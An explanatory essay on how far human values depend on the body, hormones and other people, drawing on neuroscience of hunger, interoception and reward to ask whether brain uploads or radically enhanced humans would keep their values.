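# How far human values depend on the body, hormones and other people

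## What is being asked, and how the body reaches the brain

Values are what a person cares about for its own sake and stands by on reflection, such as a child's welfare, honesty, a faith or a craft. So far, everyone who has had values has also had a body that gets hungry and tired, responds to hormones, eventually dies, and could not have survived its first years without other people. Philosophers have long asked how far values depend on these conditions, and neuroscientists are now investigating the same question. It has also become a practical one, because two technologies, neither of which exists yet, would remove some or all of the conditions.

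The question concerns two cases, brain emulation (or uploading) and radical enhancement. An upload is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as that person would. An enhanced person is a living human whom some treatment has made far more able, and who perhaps no longer ages, tires or needs others. Would either of them still care about the things people care about, or come to want something that people today would find alien?

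Much of the present interest comes from AI safety. A superintelligence, meaning a system far more able than any human at nearly everything, might pursue goals its makers never intended, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. Some people therefore hope to start from a human, who already has human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it by present methods. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not. Their claim covers only researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, with much the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They say these researchers would not have to keep their minds intact while growing into something millions of times larger.

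Others are bolder. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026), from a small San Francisco company that works on brain emulation, describes a successful upload as free from illness and death, editable, able to run faster than real time, and "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". It is not obvious that a person freed from illness and death would keep every moral intuition. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) reports that at a panel in January 2026, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg expected emulation to yield human brains in software with their alignment intact, at least at first. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred extremely paranoid uploads who alter one of the group, watch what happens, and work their way up from there. Although it opposes the research, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,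 also grants that a true emulation would help humanity greatly. It objects that partial success is more likely and would mostly speed up AI.

The question would matter even without AI. Anyone considering uploading their mind to live longer would want to know whether the upload would still love their children.

### The routes from body to brain

Interoception is the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, including heartbeat, breath, gut, temperature and energy. It supports homeostasis, the process of keeping internal states such as blood sugar within the range that allows life. The signals travel along nerves and through the blood, and the immune system uses both routes.

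The vagus nerve links the brainstem to the heart, lungs, stomach, intestines, liver and other organs. It carries some commands outwards, but 80% of its fibres lead towards the brain, according to Singer and Damasio (2025) in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*. These fibres carry signals from sensors that respond to stretch and chemicals to the nucleus tractus solitarius, a cluster of brainstem cells that connects to much of the brain. Most of the fibres lack myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates fast nerves, so they conduct slowly and are exposed to chemicals in the surrounding tissue. This exposure is important to Singer and Damasio's account, in which the body and nervous system mingle here, whereas most other nerves keep them apart.

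The spinal cord carries signals to the brain about pain, temperature and affective touch, the kind of skin contact a parent uses to soothe a baby. The 2026 review *Development of interoception* describes how these signals travel through the brainstem and the thalamus to the insula, a fold of cortex that becomes active when people attend to the state of their bodies.

The body also affects the brain through the blood, which carries hormones that act on the brain as well as on other organs. A person's endocrine state is the current level of each hormone in the blood. Most of the brain sits behind the blood–brain barrier, a tight vessel lining that restricts what can enter, but a few small regions lack it. One, the area postrema, responds to toxins and can set off vomiting. Another, the subfornical organ, responds to salt, and its signals to the hypothalamus lead the kidneys to correct the balance.

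*Cortical circuits linking peripheral inflammation to affective states* (Jun, Tang and Favuzzi, 2026) shows, mostly from work in rodents, that immune signals reach the brain through both the vagus nerve and the blood. During an infection, immune cells release cytokines, small proteins that coordinate the body's defence. Some vagus neurons respond to cytokines that promote inflammation, and a separate set responds to those that reduce it. Cytokines in the blood also reach the brain regions that lack a blood-brain barrier, where local cells activate neurons in the hypothalamus, leading to fever and loss of appetite. Elsewhere, cells in the blood vessel walls respond to cytokines by making prostaglandins, which pass into the brain tissue. The result is the familiar feeling of having flu, and a vaccine can produce a mild version of it. *Moderating effects of individual factors* cites experiments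 in which healthy people with vaccine-induced inflammation tended to be more anxious, lower in mood and more withdrawn.

Many of these signals meet in the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain. Separate groups of its neurons control hunger, thirst and sleep, and some appear to control the wish for company in a similar way. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (Cao, Ammari and colleagues, 2025) shows how two signals combine in mice. Virgin females normally ignore pups or look after them, but after a few hours without food, about 60% attacked them. The attackers were no hungrier than the rest, but they differed in the stage of their reproductive cycle. At one stage 70% attacked, and at another 32% did, in step with the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol. Hunger and these two ovarian hormones act on the same neurons, in a part of the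 hypothalamus that supports parenting, and change how readily those neurons fire. Mice cannot report what they value, so the experiment tells us more about how bodily signals combine than about which values a hungry person would stand by.

### One signal from start to finish

Hunger is the best-understood example, and it shows how many steps lie between a bodily state and a want.

Fat cells release the hormone leptin in proportion to the amount of fat, and leptin acts on the brain to lower appetite (Zhao, Laule and Rahmouni, 2025, *Central leptin pathways in metabolic homeostasis*). Even a short fast lowers leptin, while the stomach produces more of another hormone, ghrelin. Both changes affect neurons in the arcuate nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus where the blood–brain barrier is leaky. The leak lets these neurons respond to small changes in nutrients and hormones (Bombassaro, Araujo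 and Velloso, 2024, *The hypothalamus as the central regulator of energy balance*). One group, the AgRP neurons (named after agouti-related peptide, which they release), stays quiet while leptin is plentiful. When leptin falls and ghrelin rises, they become active and inhibit neurons in the neighbouring paraventricular nucleus that would otherwise suppress appetite, so the person feels hungry.

In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) traced a step between feeling hungry and looking for food in mice. Switching on AgRP neurons artificially did not raise the average level of dopamine, a chemical messenger central to motivation, but it made dopamine rise much more than usual when food appeared. The response to cocaine shrank. Acting through the paraventricular nucleus, AgRP activity had reduced the inhibition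 on dopamine neurons, making them readier to respond to food in particular. When the team silenced the dopamine neurons only as a mouse approached food, the mouse approached as often as before but ate less.

The review *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* notes that animals with active AgRP neurons will also perform learned actions to get food, and that the state is unpleasant if there is none. Hunger therefore both feels bad and makes eating more rewarding. Eating then reverses the process. The smell of food alone quiets AgRP neurons within seconds, and leptin rises again some hours after a meal. This is a simple example of homeostasis, in which a departure from the normal range produces the behaviour that corrects it.

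### Drives, moods and values

A drive is a built-in push towards or away from something, such as hunger, the avoidance of pain or the wish for company. A mood, such as irritability or gloom, is a feeling that lasts for hours or longer and affects how a person sees many things without being about any one of them. Drives and moods can change at different times. *Beyond Inflammation*, a 2025 article on arthritis and the brain, reports that patients given the cytokine interferon-alpha as a drug often lose appetite, energy and sleep early in treatment, while depression and anxiety emerge more gradually.

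Values are distinct from drives and moods. By the afternoon of a religious fast, a woman's leptin has fallen and her ghrelin has risen. She wants bread and snaps at her brother. Hormones have changed her drives and her mood, but she still thinks the fast is worth keeping, and she keeps it. A drug that blocked ghrelin might ease her craving and her temper without changing her view of the fast.

If her values had changed instead, she would see no point in fasting even after a meal and a night's sleep, and she would not regret the change. A rough test for the evidence on hormones and illness is therefore whether the new preference outlasts the bodily state and whether the person endorses it. The test is limited because people always reflect in some bodily state, and if a hormone level changes permanently, there may be no neutral moment at which to ask them.

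### Four cases and three kinds of dependence

"Without a body" can mean several things, and the hunger loop helps to tell them apart.

- **An upload with a simulated body** receives signals from a model body that runs low on energy, gets hurt and recovers, so that its simulated leptin rises and falls.
- **An upload with body signals held constant** receives a steady input, say the leptin and ghrelin of someone who has just eaten well, and never gets hungry.
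- **An upload with no body signals** is a brain model to which nothing arrives from organs, blood or immune system.
- **An enhanced person without bodily needs** still has a living brain in a living body, but does not have to eat, rest, fear death or rely on anyone.

In the third case, an upload with its leptin input at zero and the rest of the circuit intact might be ravenous. Mice that cannot make leptin overeat severely, because the hypothalamus responds to missing leptin as it does to starvation. Removing the signal may not remove the drive to eat, so a designer would have to choose which to remove.

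Work on the fruit fly has already produced crude forerunners of two of the upload cases. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's brain, without a body, in *Nature*. In March 2026, Eon Systems showed a brain model based on that work and connected it to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that only the connection between brain and body was new, and that Eon had not yet released that part. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* objected to the label "fruit fly upload" and asked for agreed tests of success.

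Values might depend on the body in three ways, and people who disagree about uploads often have different ones in mind.

*Acquiring dependence* means that a creature needs a body to form values. A baby, for example, may learn to care about people through being fed, held and soothed. If this is the only dependence, an adult's upload would keep the adult's values, because they have already formed. But a newborn's brain run without a body might never come to value anything we would recognise.

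*Sustaining dependence* means that a person needs the body's signals to keep having values. If values depend on the body in this way, caring should fade once the signals stop, probably soon, and return if the signals resume.

*Circumstantial dependence* means that certain values make sense only in an embodied creature's situation, as courage requires danger and thrift requires scarcity. If that situation changed, the values would change slowly, as the reasons for acting on them fell away. An upload who cannot be harmed might remember why courage mattered but gradually stop having occasions to use it. Simulating the heart or gut more accurately would not prevent this unless the simulated body could also be harmed.

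| | Acquiring only | Sustaining | Circumstantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated body | Values stay | Values stay, if the simulation is good enough | Values stay only if the simulated body can truly starve, sicken or die |
| Signals held constant | Values stay | Unclear: a steady signal may be enough, or it may have to vary with how the body fares | Values tied to need and danger lose their point |
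| No body signals | Values stay | Values fade | Values tied to need and danger lose their point |
| Enhanced person | Values stay | Values mostly stay, since organs and hormones still act on the brain | Values tied to need, death and reliance on others lose their point |

All three can also be true at once, or be true of some values and not others. Love of one's children might need a body to start but not to continue, while people could stop valuing thrift if scarcity ended.

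There are four competing views of what would happen. The first, which draws on work such as Singer and Damasio's on the feelings that accompany homeostasis, is that values grow out of keeping a body alive, so a mind without that task would eventually have nothing to care about. The second, on which Eon Systems bases its hopes, is that a person's values lie in the structure of the brain and a faithful copy would keep them. The third, held mostly by philosophers, is that much of what people value depends on their being mortal, having needs and relying on one another, and would no longer make sense for a being free of all three conditions. Finally, some writers think the focus on the body is mistaken, because minds that can edit themselves and must compete with other such minds would change their values whatever body they had.

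## The view that values come from keeping a body alive

A thermostat and a lizard both regulate temperature. If the thermostat breaks, the room gets cold and the thermostat is no worse off, but a lizard that cannot warm itself dies. People who think values come from keeping a body alive use this difference to explain why things can matter to a lizard, and in a far richer way to a person, but not to a thermostat.

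The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early version of the argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a rock, an organism lasts only by taking in new matter and shedding old, so it has to keep acting to exist, and it can fail. Jonas thought this was where concern began, long before human thought.

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, cite Jonas and turn the idea into an engineering proposal. They point out that AI researchers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They propose building robots from soft materials and giving them the overriding goal of preserving themselves. Such a machine might come to care about its actions because its survival would depend on them. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, later defined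 the kind of body this requires. They call a body vulnerable if its condition affects its ability to look after itself, so that deterioration makes recovery harder. A phone that works as well at 10% charge as at 90% is not vulnerable in this sense.

Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist, has defended the role of the body in thought since the early 1990s. In his latest book, *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness* (2026), he argues that consciousness began as a way of regulating complex, vulnerable organisms. It starts with feelings such as thirst, cold, pain and well-being, through which an animal senses how its life is going and that the life is its own. He writes that artificial minds "have nothing to lose", in a passage quoted in Cooperman's *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* (2026). In a Nautilus interview, *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he allowed that a vulnerable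 robot might become conscious, though not in the way we are. Someone can unplug or destroy a robot, but it does not grow up, age and decline.

Damasio's main evidence comes from patients with brain injuries. He told Nautilus that large injuries to the cortex impair consciousness, but damage to the brainstem, where the vagus nerve delivers signals from the body, can abolish it. But the brainstem also keeps the rest of the brain awake, so these cases do not show that patients lost consciousness because they lost the body's signals.

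Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, comes to a similar position through a theory of perception. Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on being alive, and he makes the same case for general readers in a prize-winning essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. In this account, the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. Prediction also makes control possible, and the brain most needs to control the condition of its body. Emotions and moods are how this control feels to the person, which is why they mostly reflect whether things are going well or badly.

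Seth therefore doubts that uploading would work. He argues that a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet, and that a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness were a kind of computation. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that a simulated calculator does add, so the question is whether minds are more like storms or calculators. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, is sympathetic to Seth's approach but argues that most of the properties on Seth's list might not be unique to living things. Seth says that he has no conclusive argument and that his position is a minority one. An upload that felt nothing might still go to great lengths to protect its children, and Seth's position, which is about consciousness, doesn't settle whether we should say that it valued them.

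The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the body is central to all mental life, including thought. Her key term is allostasis, in which the brain anticipates the body's needs and prepares to meet them. Her group scanned almost 700 people at rest and identified a system for allostasis that spans two of the brain's best-known large networks. *Cortical and subcortical mapping of the human allostatic–interoceptive system* followed up on this work with a more powerful scanner. In Mass General Brigham's *State of the Art 7 Tesla MRI Maps Human Brain*, the researchers place regulation of the body at the brain's "functional core".

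Barrett and the neuroscientist Earl Miller (2026) apply the idea to how the brain sorts things into categories such as "threat", "reward" and "value". An animal receives far more signals than it can respond to one by one, so its brain compresses them into a few categories that guide action. Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (2026) gives the example of a sudden rhythmic patter, which a person hears as a pigeon taking off on an open street but as a stranger's footsteps in a dark alley. According to Barrett and Miller, each category includes plans for the heart, gut and other organs as well as for the muscles. On this view, preparing the heart to race is part of judging the footsteps to be a threat, and can begin before that judgement is complete.

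If they are right, the brain has no separate store of values that merely takes input from the body. But the categories contain plans for organs, and a brain could in principle keep making such plans after the organs were gone. Researchers also disagree about how much the body's signals contribute. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* contrasts Barrett's theory with that of the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, and objects that her emphasis on interoception fits poorly with the evidence on the James–Lange theory, the old idea that an emotion is the perception of changes in one's own body. For Rolls, emotions are states that rewards and punishments produce, and they give us goals. In his view, many rewards help regulate the body, but that is not what makes them rewards.

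### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily) is an attempt to explain how the state of the body could affect a decision about, say, money or friendship. He developed it in the 1990s to understand why patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, still reasoned well but made ruinous choices in their own lives.

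Suppose a woman invests in a friend's restaurant and loses her savings. Her stomach tightens and her heart races when she hears the news. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex records a link between this kind of situation and this kind of bodily state. The link stores only a means of bringing the feeling back, not the facts or the feeling itself. Years later, another friend proposes a business. As she imagines how it might turn out, the link recreates something like the old bodily state, and the brain areas that represent the body register it. This marks the imagined outcome as bad. She may notice a sinking sensation, or she may be biased without knowing it. Either way, she quickly drops some options and has fewer left to reason about.

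The bodily state can return by two routes. In what Damasio calls the body loop, her stomach tightens and the brain senses it. In the "as-if" body loop, the brain bypasses the stomach and produces the corresponding pattern in the areas that represent the body. Damasio and his colleagues think the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, but that adults may now use it less often than the as-if loop.

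This weakens the hypothesis as an argument against uploading. An adult's upload would inherit both the links and the as-if loop, so it could be put off by a bad investment without having a body. The hypothesis gives good reason to think that a person needs a body to acquire markers, which the previous section called acquiring dependence, but much less reason to think that an adult needs one to keep using them. It is unclear how well an upload could form new markers, since the as-if loop reproduces bodily patterns that the brain learned from a body.

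### Reward as a return to the set point

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent learns, by trial and error, to get more reward. The standard theory takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, object that this is circular, because it explains behavior as seeking reward while defining reward as whatever animals seek. They instead define reward by how it benefits the body.

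Each bodily variable, such as glucose or temperature, has a set point, the ideal level that the body defends. The drive D is the distance of the body's present state from its set points:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m determine how steeply the drive grows as the body gets further away. Reward is the reduction in drive from one moment to the next. In Yoshida and Man's version, which adds a scaling constant β, it is

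r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

Take energy alone, with a set point of 10, and let n be twice m, so that the drive is simply the squared distance.

| Energy before and after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 16 | 4 | 12β |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | β |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 4 | −3β |
| Signal frozen at 6 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Signal frozen at 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit of food is worth 6β to the hungry animal and β to the nearly full one, while overeating is a punishment. An unmet need also reduces the value of meeting other needs. Keramati and Gutkin remark that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach. If the animal that goes from 6 to 8 is also short of water by 4 units, then with n = 4 and m = 2 the same meal is worth only about 6β, half its previous value.

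They also prove that an animal which maximises this kind of reward keeps its body as stable as possible, provided that it counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. Let γ, a number below 1, be the factor by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Setting β to 1, the discounted rewards on the way to the set point add up to

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of later drives)

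The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so an animal can get more reward only by spending less time far from the set point. With γ = 0.9, an animal that starts at 6 and eats two units at each of two meals gets a reward of 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6. One that waits a step and then eats all four units gets 0.9 × 16 = 14.4. Without discounting, both would get 16, so the animal would have no reason to eat sooner.

The theory also explains some behaviour that looks wasteful. Ethanol lowers a rat's temperature, but when a cue came before each daily injection, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to counter the cooling before it began. The theory therefore explains hunger, thirst and temperature control well, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive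 State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends it to the craving for salt.

The last two rows of the table matter most for uploads. If a designer freezes the signal at any level, the drive is the same before and after every act, so no act earns any reward. With the signal frozen at 6, an upload has a strong drive that nothing relieves, and with it frozen at 10, the upload has no drive.

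Real animals, however, do not wait for digestion to be rewarded. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from the taste of food how much good it will do, and computes the reward from that estimate. This would explain why thirsty animals learn to work for water in the mouth but not for water that goes straight into the stomach through a tube. If an upload's reward is computed this way, the level at which its energy signal is frozen matters a great deal. At 6, every mouthful that tastes like two units of energy gives a reward of 12β, and the upload never feels full. At 10, the same mouthful looks like overeating and gives a reward of −4β. A designer who assumed a constant signal was neutral could therefore produce a glutton or someone who finds food repellent. If the upload can learn that the taste no longer leads to anything, its estimate should fall towards zero and the effect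 should wear off.

### What happens to wants already learned

People who are uploaded will already have a lifetime of wants, most of them for things that don't directly feed or warm anyone. In reinforcement learning, money becomes desirable because it predicts things that do feed or warm people. A common learning rule moves the value of an action a fraction of the way towards the reward it just produced. If that fraction is a tenth and the reward is now always zero, the value falls by 10% with each attempt and by about half after seven. Animals behave roughly this way. Thirsty animals that had learned to get water from a green key gradually stopped using it once the water stopped.

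So an upload with frozen signals might at first seem like itself. It would go to work, save money and plan dinners, but it would slowly lose interest in these activities because none brought any reward. It would keep the wants it seldom acted on longest, because it would have few disappointments to learn from. If the designers had switched off learning, it would keep its old wants indefinitely but could not acquire new ones.

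Other models treat the bodily state as a multiplier on values the brain has already learned. Keramati and Gutkin discuss one of these, incentive salience theory, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends their framework to include this kind of effect. If such a multiplier exists, an upload frozen in a well-fed state would immediately stop wanting food, but it would keep the learned value and want food again once the hunger signal returned, whereas an upload that had unlearned its wants would have to relearn them. The difference would matter to anyone trying to repair an upload that had become apathetic.

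However, explaining these wants is far from explaining values. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory applies only to rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily variable, and that extending it to social rewards and novelty is a key challenge. They also note that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young. Yoshida and Man found that simulated agents shared food only when the programmers made one agent's drive depend on the other's. The equation does not yet cover most of what people value in children, honesty, a craft or a faith. The woman keeping a religious fast, from the previous section, lets her drive climb all day and would do the same tomorrow. She may have learned to value the fast from people who fed and comforted her. But many people have kept a faith that deprived them of both food and comfort, which is hard to explain if they valued it only as a distant predictor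 of the two, because their faith should then have weakened when it stopped leading to either.

### What a copied brain would leave out

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks discussions of human values focus too much on the brain. The body has thousands of adaptations, including defences against cancer, the exchanges between mother and fetus in pregnancy, and the control of blood pressure. The brain mostly does not model these adaptations and cannot report on them, which is why, Miller points out, people had to dissect corpses to learn anatomy. He regards the adaptations as implicit values of the body, and worries that AI systems that attend only to what people say they want will miss them. One of his examples is an anorexic girl who says she should not eat today while her heart is close to failing.

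Miller is surely right that an upload made from a brain scan would lose nearly all of this, and that asking the person beforehand would not help, since the person does not know most of it. It is less clear that the upload would lose anything the person valued. A liver's regulation of blood sugar is a goal only in the sense that a thermostat has a goal, and nobody endorses it on reflection. People care about not dying of cancer, but an upload has no cells that could become cancerous. Miller himself thinks the brain should sometimes overrule the body, as when a dying patient refuses further treatment. His argument is strongest where a bodily process that people don't report affects what they care about, as hormones may do, because leaving it out of the copy could change the person without anyone choosing that.

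The historian Michael Bess goes further in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, arguing that a person exists over time, through exchanges between brain, body, surroundings and other people. A momentary scan of brain activity therefore can't capture a person, just as a millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth can't capture the symphony. Even with a complete record, he argues, the receiving machine would need hormones, pain, hunger, disease and lapses of memory, and would have to live among parents, friends and enemies, with jealousies and demands for reciprocity. Otherwise the result would "in no way be recognizably human".

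Bess uses this to pose a dilemma for people who want to be uploaded. If the machine reproduces all our limits, they gain little beyond durability and a spare body in case of accidents. If it removes the limits, they no longer exist to enjoy their new powers. But he does not say how much of the list is necessary. Some people are born unable to feel pain and others have outlived everyone they knew, yet we readily recognise them all as human. Nobody has ever lacked everything on the list at once, so Bess may still be right about an upload that did. But being "recognisably human" is a broader standard than keeping one's values, since an upload could be a very strange companion and still love its daughter.

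### Does a bodily origin imply a bodily need?

Much of the case for this view is about origins. *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*, written by one of Barrett's collaborators, argues that brains probably evolved because moving bodies needed better control of their energy, not in order to produce emotions or thoughts. Even if that is true, and feelings began as reports on the body and values grew out of feelings, it does not follow that values still need a body. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, but tropical birds can fly with feathers even though they do not need the insulation.

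Even if values originated in keeping a body alive, a defender of this view needs a further claim to show that they still depend on one. One option is to claim that caring still depends on signals from the body and would fail without them. People who have lost some of those signals can help to test this factual claim. Another option is to follow Jonas and say that being at risk is part of what it is for something to matter. An upload that could not die would then have no values, and no behaviour, even centuries of devotion to its family, would count as evidence that it did. This makes the claim very hard to refute, but it also means that we can't use it to predict what an upload would do.

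Some of Damasio's remarks suggest a more modest version of this view. When Nautilus asked him how natural intelligence could explain someone like Donald Trump, he answered that people have their own sets of values and that he did not think we need biology to explain them. He added that consciousness makes it possible to behave well or badly, and that education and example influence which we do. On this account, the body explains why anything matters to us, while upbringing and experience explain why one person cares about honesty and another about winning. That seems right to me, since people with very similar bodies have fought wars over their values.

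Even on the modest version, losing the body could be a serious loss. A value has a content, which a person can state, and a force, which moves the person to act. Someone in a deep depression may sincerely say that her children matter more than anything, yet be unable to get up and make their breakfast. If the force comes from the body, an upload without a body could describe its values perfectly and do nothing about them.

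### What the view predicts for the four cases

Supporters disagree most about the upload with a simulated body. The reward equation requires only a variable that can change, and Keramati and Gutkin's agents were themselves simulations, so on their theory the upload should keep its bodily wants. Man and Damasio's argument suggests that the simulated body must also really be able to fail, and that the upload must lose its abilities when it does. An operator who restored the upload from a backup whenever it starved would remove the risk that, on their argument, makes things matter to it. Seth would expect the upload at most to behave as if it cared, probably without feeling anything.

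If body signals are held constant, the upload should start out normal and then become apathetic. It should lose bodily wants first, then the wants it had learned through them. The as-if loop might slow this decline by reproducing old feelings from memory.

The upload with no body signals is the clearest test of this view, which predicts that the upload's caring will fade. If it still acted on its old values after many years, the claim that values need continuing signals from a body would be false. However, an energy signal stuck at zero would act like missing leptin and leave the upload starving, with a drive of 100 in the worked example.

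An enhanced person still has living cells that burn fuel and repair themselves, which should be enough for Seth, and probably for Damasio, to expect her values largely to survive. But if her body never leaves its set points, her drive in the equation is always zero and nothing she does can reduce it, which puts her in the same row of the table as the upload frozen at 10. Her reasons for acting would have to come from curiosity, affection or other motives that the equation does not yet include.

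## The view that values are held in the brain and would survive copying

People who think values are held in the brain say the body affects what a person wants only by changing what happens in the brain. An empty stomach, for example, would not make anyone look for food if it sent no signal to the brain. They say the same of hormones, illness and fatigue, so a copy of the brain that receives the right signals should want what the person wanted.

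The argument can be put more exactly. Let s be the complete state of a brain at one moment, including its chemistry and the strength of every connection between its neurons. Let x be everything that reaches it from outside, from the light on the retinas to the leptin in the blood. What happens next depends on both:

action = g(s, x)

next state = f(s, x)

The body's present condition is part of x, and its past has left traces in s, such as a fear of dogs or a love of the sea. If an upload has the same s, follows the same rules f and g, and receives the same x, it will do what the person would have done. (Strictly, because neurons are noisy, it will be as likely as the person to do each thing.) That includes what it says when asked whether, on reflection, it stands by its faith or its marriage.

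This argument is hard to fault as far as it goes. Seth could still say that the upload feels nothing, but he would have to grant that it acts and argues like the person. However, the argument covers little more than the upload's first day. Its new life will give it a different x, especially if it has to compete for work with copies of itself, as the economist Robin Hanson imagines. Its s will then drift away from the one the person would have had, much as an emigrant's does. Whether it keeps its values depends on how values change once they have formed, and people who agree that a copy would start out the same disagree about that.

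The argument also leaves open how much of a body is needed to supply x. SelfAwarePatterns' *Why embodiment does not make mind copying impossible*, a 2017 blog post replying to Seth, accepts that brains have strong expectations about the bodies they are in. It concludes that a copied mind would need a body, but that a virtual one would be enough. The post points out that people with a completely severed upper spinal cord remain mentally the same people, and that surgeons used to treat ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve to the stomach without damaging their patients' minds. A reader objected that these patients had already lived with an intact body, and that people who had never had the connections would make a better test. The objection is fair, because we can't learn from an adult's injury whether values need a body to form.

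### Quadriplegics and cocaine

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, replied online to a critic who held that love, caring and family are inseparable from the biological body. The critic expected enhanced people who stayed largely biological to keep these values, and digital minds to lose them. Byrnes answered that people who have been quadriplegic all their lives can love. If someone replaced such a person's brain with a perfect emulation and gave it similar inputs and outputs, he asked, wouldn't it still love?

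The critic replied that a quadriplegic person needs comfort and could easily die, and so has every reason to express love, whereas a digital copy of the same brain would need less care and be more interested in things like switching to a different body. The critic also argued that an identical brain on a steady drip of cocaine, or permanently drunk, would have different values, although only its inputs had changed. This baffled Byrnes, who pointed out that cocaine and alcohol work by affecting the brain, so their effects are evidence that the mind comes from the brain. He compared the critic to someone who denies that a car's engine produces its torque because an engine thrown into the ocean produces none. The critic accepted the comparison, since an engine does need the right surroundings, and the exchange ended there.

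Lifelong quadriplegia shows that people can develop lasting love without being able to move their limbs and with little or no feeling below the neck, so a person does not have to walk, embrace or fight in order to care. It shows much less about the heart and gut, because quadriplegic people still have a vagus nerve, hormones in their blood and an immune system. It also does not establish the conclusion about emulation, which depends on the condition of "similar inputs and outputs", that is, on keeping x the same.

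Byrnes is right in principle about cocaine. The drug changes s rather than acting only as an input, because it blocks the reabsorption of dopamine and repeated use alters connections between neurons. But the example should worry anyone planning an upload, because it shows that the same wiring can produce different wants under different chemistry. A scan that recorded only the wiring would leave the person's wants partly undecided, so the copy's wants would also depend on how well engineers could simulate the body's chemistry. It is less clear that the drug changes values. Many people addicted to cocaine hate the craving, and if a value is a preference that someone endorses and still has when sober, their craving is a drive rather than a value.

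Byrnes did not answer the remark about need. The copying argument cannot answer it, because the remark concerns what would happen to a copy later, in a life where nothing threatened it. His theory of the brain does contain an answer. Evolution may have given people a drive to care because they needed one another, but once they have the drive, it works whether or not they need anyone.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

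Byrnes hopes to find out how people come to care about one another, so that engineers could build something similar into a future AI that learns as the brain does. *Two subsystems*, the third part of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (last revised in January 2026), divides the brain in two.

The learning part includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its output is useless early in life and improves with experience, like that of an artificial neural network. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes determine how it works. It contains instructions for vomiting and goosebumps, for example. When a person is short of food, it produces hunger and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain.

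The brainstem's most relevant job here is to send rewards to the learning part of the brain. Byrnes thinks squirrels and humans learn in roughly similar ways but become so different partly because their brainstems reward different things, such as burying nuts for squirrels and gaining social status for humans. He calls this account oversimplified. Similarly, the same machine learning program can become good at either chess or Go, depending on what earns it a reward.

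A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, because the shape is often a bird of prey. Byrnes uses this reflex to explain why the two parts each need their own senses. The visual cortex organises itself during the mouse's life, so no gene can specify in advance which of its neurons will represent a bird. The reflex therefore depends on a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem. The problem is harder for human values, because genes can build a detector for a looming shape but not for debt, popularity or the news that a friend has lost her job.

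Byrnes nevertheless holds that every motive, including the admirable ones, ultimately comes from the steering part. He is arguing against Jeff Hawkins, a brain theorist who describes the neocortex as the intelligent self, trapped in a body that an ignorant "old brain" largely controls. Byrnes replies that if the neocortex has no goals of its own, as Hawkins also says, it can't be the part that longs for a better future. He also rejects the idea that one part is older than the other, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, probably had simple versions of both.

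Byrnes's evidence is that people can understand ethics without caring about it. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and says they could explain what was honourable or just but were not moved by it. If someone told you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you would ask why, and no answer would persuade you unless it eventually reached something you already found appealing. In ethics, Byrnes thinks, the chain of reasons ends at innate social drives. The sociopaths' cases suggest that understanding a value is not enough to make someone hold it, but they do not show where the difference lies, since the sociopaths' amygdala or cortex may be unusual too.

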